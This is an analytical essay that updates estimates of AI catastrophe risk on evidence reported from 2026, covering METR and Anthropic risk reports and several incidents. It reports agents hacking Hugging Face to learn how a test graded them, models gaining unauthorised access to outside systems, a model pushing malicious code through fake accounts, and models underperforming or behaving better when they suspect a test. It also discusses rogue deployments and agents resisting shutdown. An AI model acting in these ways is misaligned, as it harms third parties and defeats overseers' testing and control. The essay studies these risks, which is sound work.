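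The chip step is still open, and faster AI research doesn't settle it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had doubted that AI would do much to speed up progress on chips, whose energy efficiency is running into physical limits. Better software may reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, but it isn't evidence of how quickly companies will build factories and power plants.

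### Updating when a condition comes true

The same check applies to Carlsmith's premises. The first two, that APS systems become feasible to build and that people have strong incentives to build them, now look close to settled. Companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as equal to a nation-state's. Someone who thinks such systems count as APS systems can raise Carlsmith's 65% and 80% for these premises to 100%. If his other estimates stay the same, his total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%.

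This is the correct answer for someone who learns only that both premises are true, because the later probabilities already assume they are. But people also see how the premises came true, so those probabilities, which average over all the ways that could have happened, no longer apply.

Suppose the 9.9% was roughly an average over two possibilities: a 60% chance that powerful systems would arrive gradually, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that they would arrive suddenly, with a 17% risk. Someone who watches them arrive should then raise the estimate to 17% if the arrival is sudden and lower it to 5% if it is gradual. The gradual case returns the estimate to its original value, even though two premises have come true.

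The events of 2026 were also evidence about the third premise, that alignment is hard. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them. If such an incident is three times as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy, Carlsmith's 40% for that premise becomes 67%, and the total rises from 9.9% to 16.5%. If the incident also frightens developers into taking more care, so that the fourth premise falls from 65% to 45%, the total falls to 11.4%.

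People will disagree about the factor of three. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incident was mainly a security failure and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. If so, lax security would have led to much the same result whether alignment was hard or easy, so the factor is closer to one and the probability of the third premise barely changes.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shows how to update one step at a time. After METR published its study of Anthropic, Davidson separated two conclusions that readers might draw from it. One is that AI will soon automate AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson moved strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second, which depends on a feedback loop with three stages:

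- Better models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- More research work adds up to more total progress in research, even without more computing power for experiments. Davidson made only a minor change here. A doubling of speed rules out the strictest bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing could still slow things down later.
- More research effort produces better models. The evidence makes this link look slightly stronger.

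Davidson also points out that the first and third stages are competing explanations of the same fact. Progress has sped up, so a sceptic who doubts that AI did much of the research has to conclude that research has become more productive for some other reason. An analyst who attributed the whole speed-up to each explanation would count it twice.

### When one condition is missing

A missing condition can be reassuring, because a catastrophe that needs several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. An inability argument applies this to capability. If a model can't do something the threat requires, that model can't carry out the threat. This argument is attractive because people can make it without knowing the model's goals.

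Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on such an argument. The first of its eight main claims about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit any damage.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.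 Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If limited capability is doing most of the work, the conclusion expires when the capability arrives. A run of documents suggests that this margin has been shrinking:

- In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low". By August 2026 Anthropic's rating was "low".
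- In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but rejected Anthropic's evidence for this. METR relied on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.
- In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it likely that the model could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.
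- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The time-horizon trend gives a rough idea of how long such an argument can last. From 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in under ten months. The 27-hour starting point is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the starting point would move the date by only about four months.

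A time horizon, though, describes the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how dangerous the model is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents do much worse when graders judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Skorburg argues that this unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now, because a long plan would fail at some step. The argument is reasonable if people shut the system down after a failed attempt, but it is much weaker if failures go unnoticed, because even a very unreliable system could then keep trying until one attempt worked.

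Inability arguments can also fail while the model stays the same, most simply because the tests are too easy. Before testing Mythos 5, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The estimate's range, from 8.5 to 55 hours, is too wide to rule much out.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, perhaps because it has learned to behave differently when it detects one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test misses the ability in a quarter of the models that have it. A model without the ability always passes. After a pass, the chance falls to 5.9%. If models with the ability detect the test and underperform, so that it misses 80% of them, the chance falls only to 16.7%. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities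 and greater awareness of testing among the limitations of its own assessment.

In other cases the missing ability was never necessary. METR's May review criticised Anthropic for asking whether a model could fully automate research, when a large speed-up short of that could also contribute to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so a limit on what one agent could do alone would not have limited the group. Readers could easily make the same mistake with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate. They accept that cost doesn't matter for a superintelligence that needs to carry out a single devastating attack. High costs can therefore rule out their version of AGI without ruling out that threat.

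Finally, people can be wrong about whether a condition is absent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anyone who had counted internet access as a missing condition would have been relying on a setting that nobody had checked.

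METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better model because it treats the conditions separately. It assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very robust. Companies can therefore monitor whether agents are getting better at surviving an attempt to shut them down. But METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so even firm evidence that agents can't make a rogue deployment robust would rule out only one route to losing that control.

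### Small incidents and the human response

The conditions about human response are the hardest to check in advance. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that people don't act adequately on smaller failures, and his fifth is that they don't contain a much larger one. Several small failures in 2026 gave some evidence about the fourth premise.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had internet access but not the released version's cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real,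 unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also stated more often that they were probably in a test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the underlying problem may remain. Suppose an older model attacks in 40% of runs and a newer one in 10%. If the newer model suspects a test in 80% of its runs and attacks in 2.5% of those, it attacks in 40% of the rest. Its behaviour when it believes the situation is real would be no better than before. The overall rate can't distinguish this from a real improvement, so testers need to report the two kinds of run separately. Even then, a model may suspect a test without mentioning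 it.

Anthropic was slow to notice the failures. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three of its four cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Disclosure was slow too. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German wiki in the spring and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before the public did.

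Companies changed course once the incidents were public. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development on 7 August, after the model made significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily also reported that, following the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. She also warns that the risk is hard to bound confidently even a few months ahead, and that training may have made models better at the companies' alignment tests without making them safer.

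Kapoor and Narayanan take some encouragement from this, because the misbehaviour became visible while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and because the public reaction was fierce. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Yudkowsky and his co-authors stress the delays and the fact that the Hugging Face incident was much worse than OpenAI's first account suggested.

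Both readings fit the fourth premise. To estimate how much the evidence might change its probability, suppose the premise has a 30% chance of being true if society learns well from accidents and a 90% chance if it learns badly. Carlsmith's 65% for the premise then implies a 58% chance that society learns badly. If the slow detection and disclosure were twice as likely in a society that learns badly, and the pauses 1.5 times as likely in one that learns well, the premise's probability would rise only from 65% to 69%. A reader who gave more weight to the pauses than to the slow detection and disclosure would lower it slightly.

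The fifth premise is harder to test with incidents this small. A company loses little by stopping a test, and none of these companies had to regain control of systems that its customers depended on. The known incidents also come from agents that left traces, so we can't infer from them how often people would catch agents that were better at hiding. A larger disaster would give governments a much stronger reason to act, as Carlsmith expected, but it would probably also involve systems that were harder to stop.

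Before any such disaster, we can compare how quickly people discover failures with how quickly models improve. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. At METR's estimated pace, time horizons grow almost fourfold in that period, so a company may already be using a much more capable model when it learns what an earlier one did. The UK institute's incident became public within weeks. If discovery times keep falling faster than capabilities grow, that would be a good reason to lower the estimate for the fourth premise and a modest reason to lower the estimate for the fifth.
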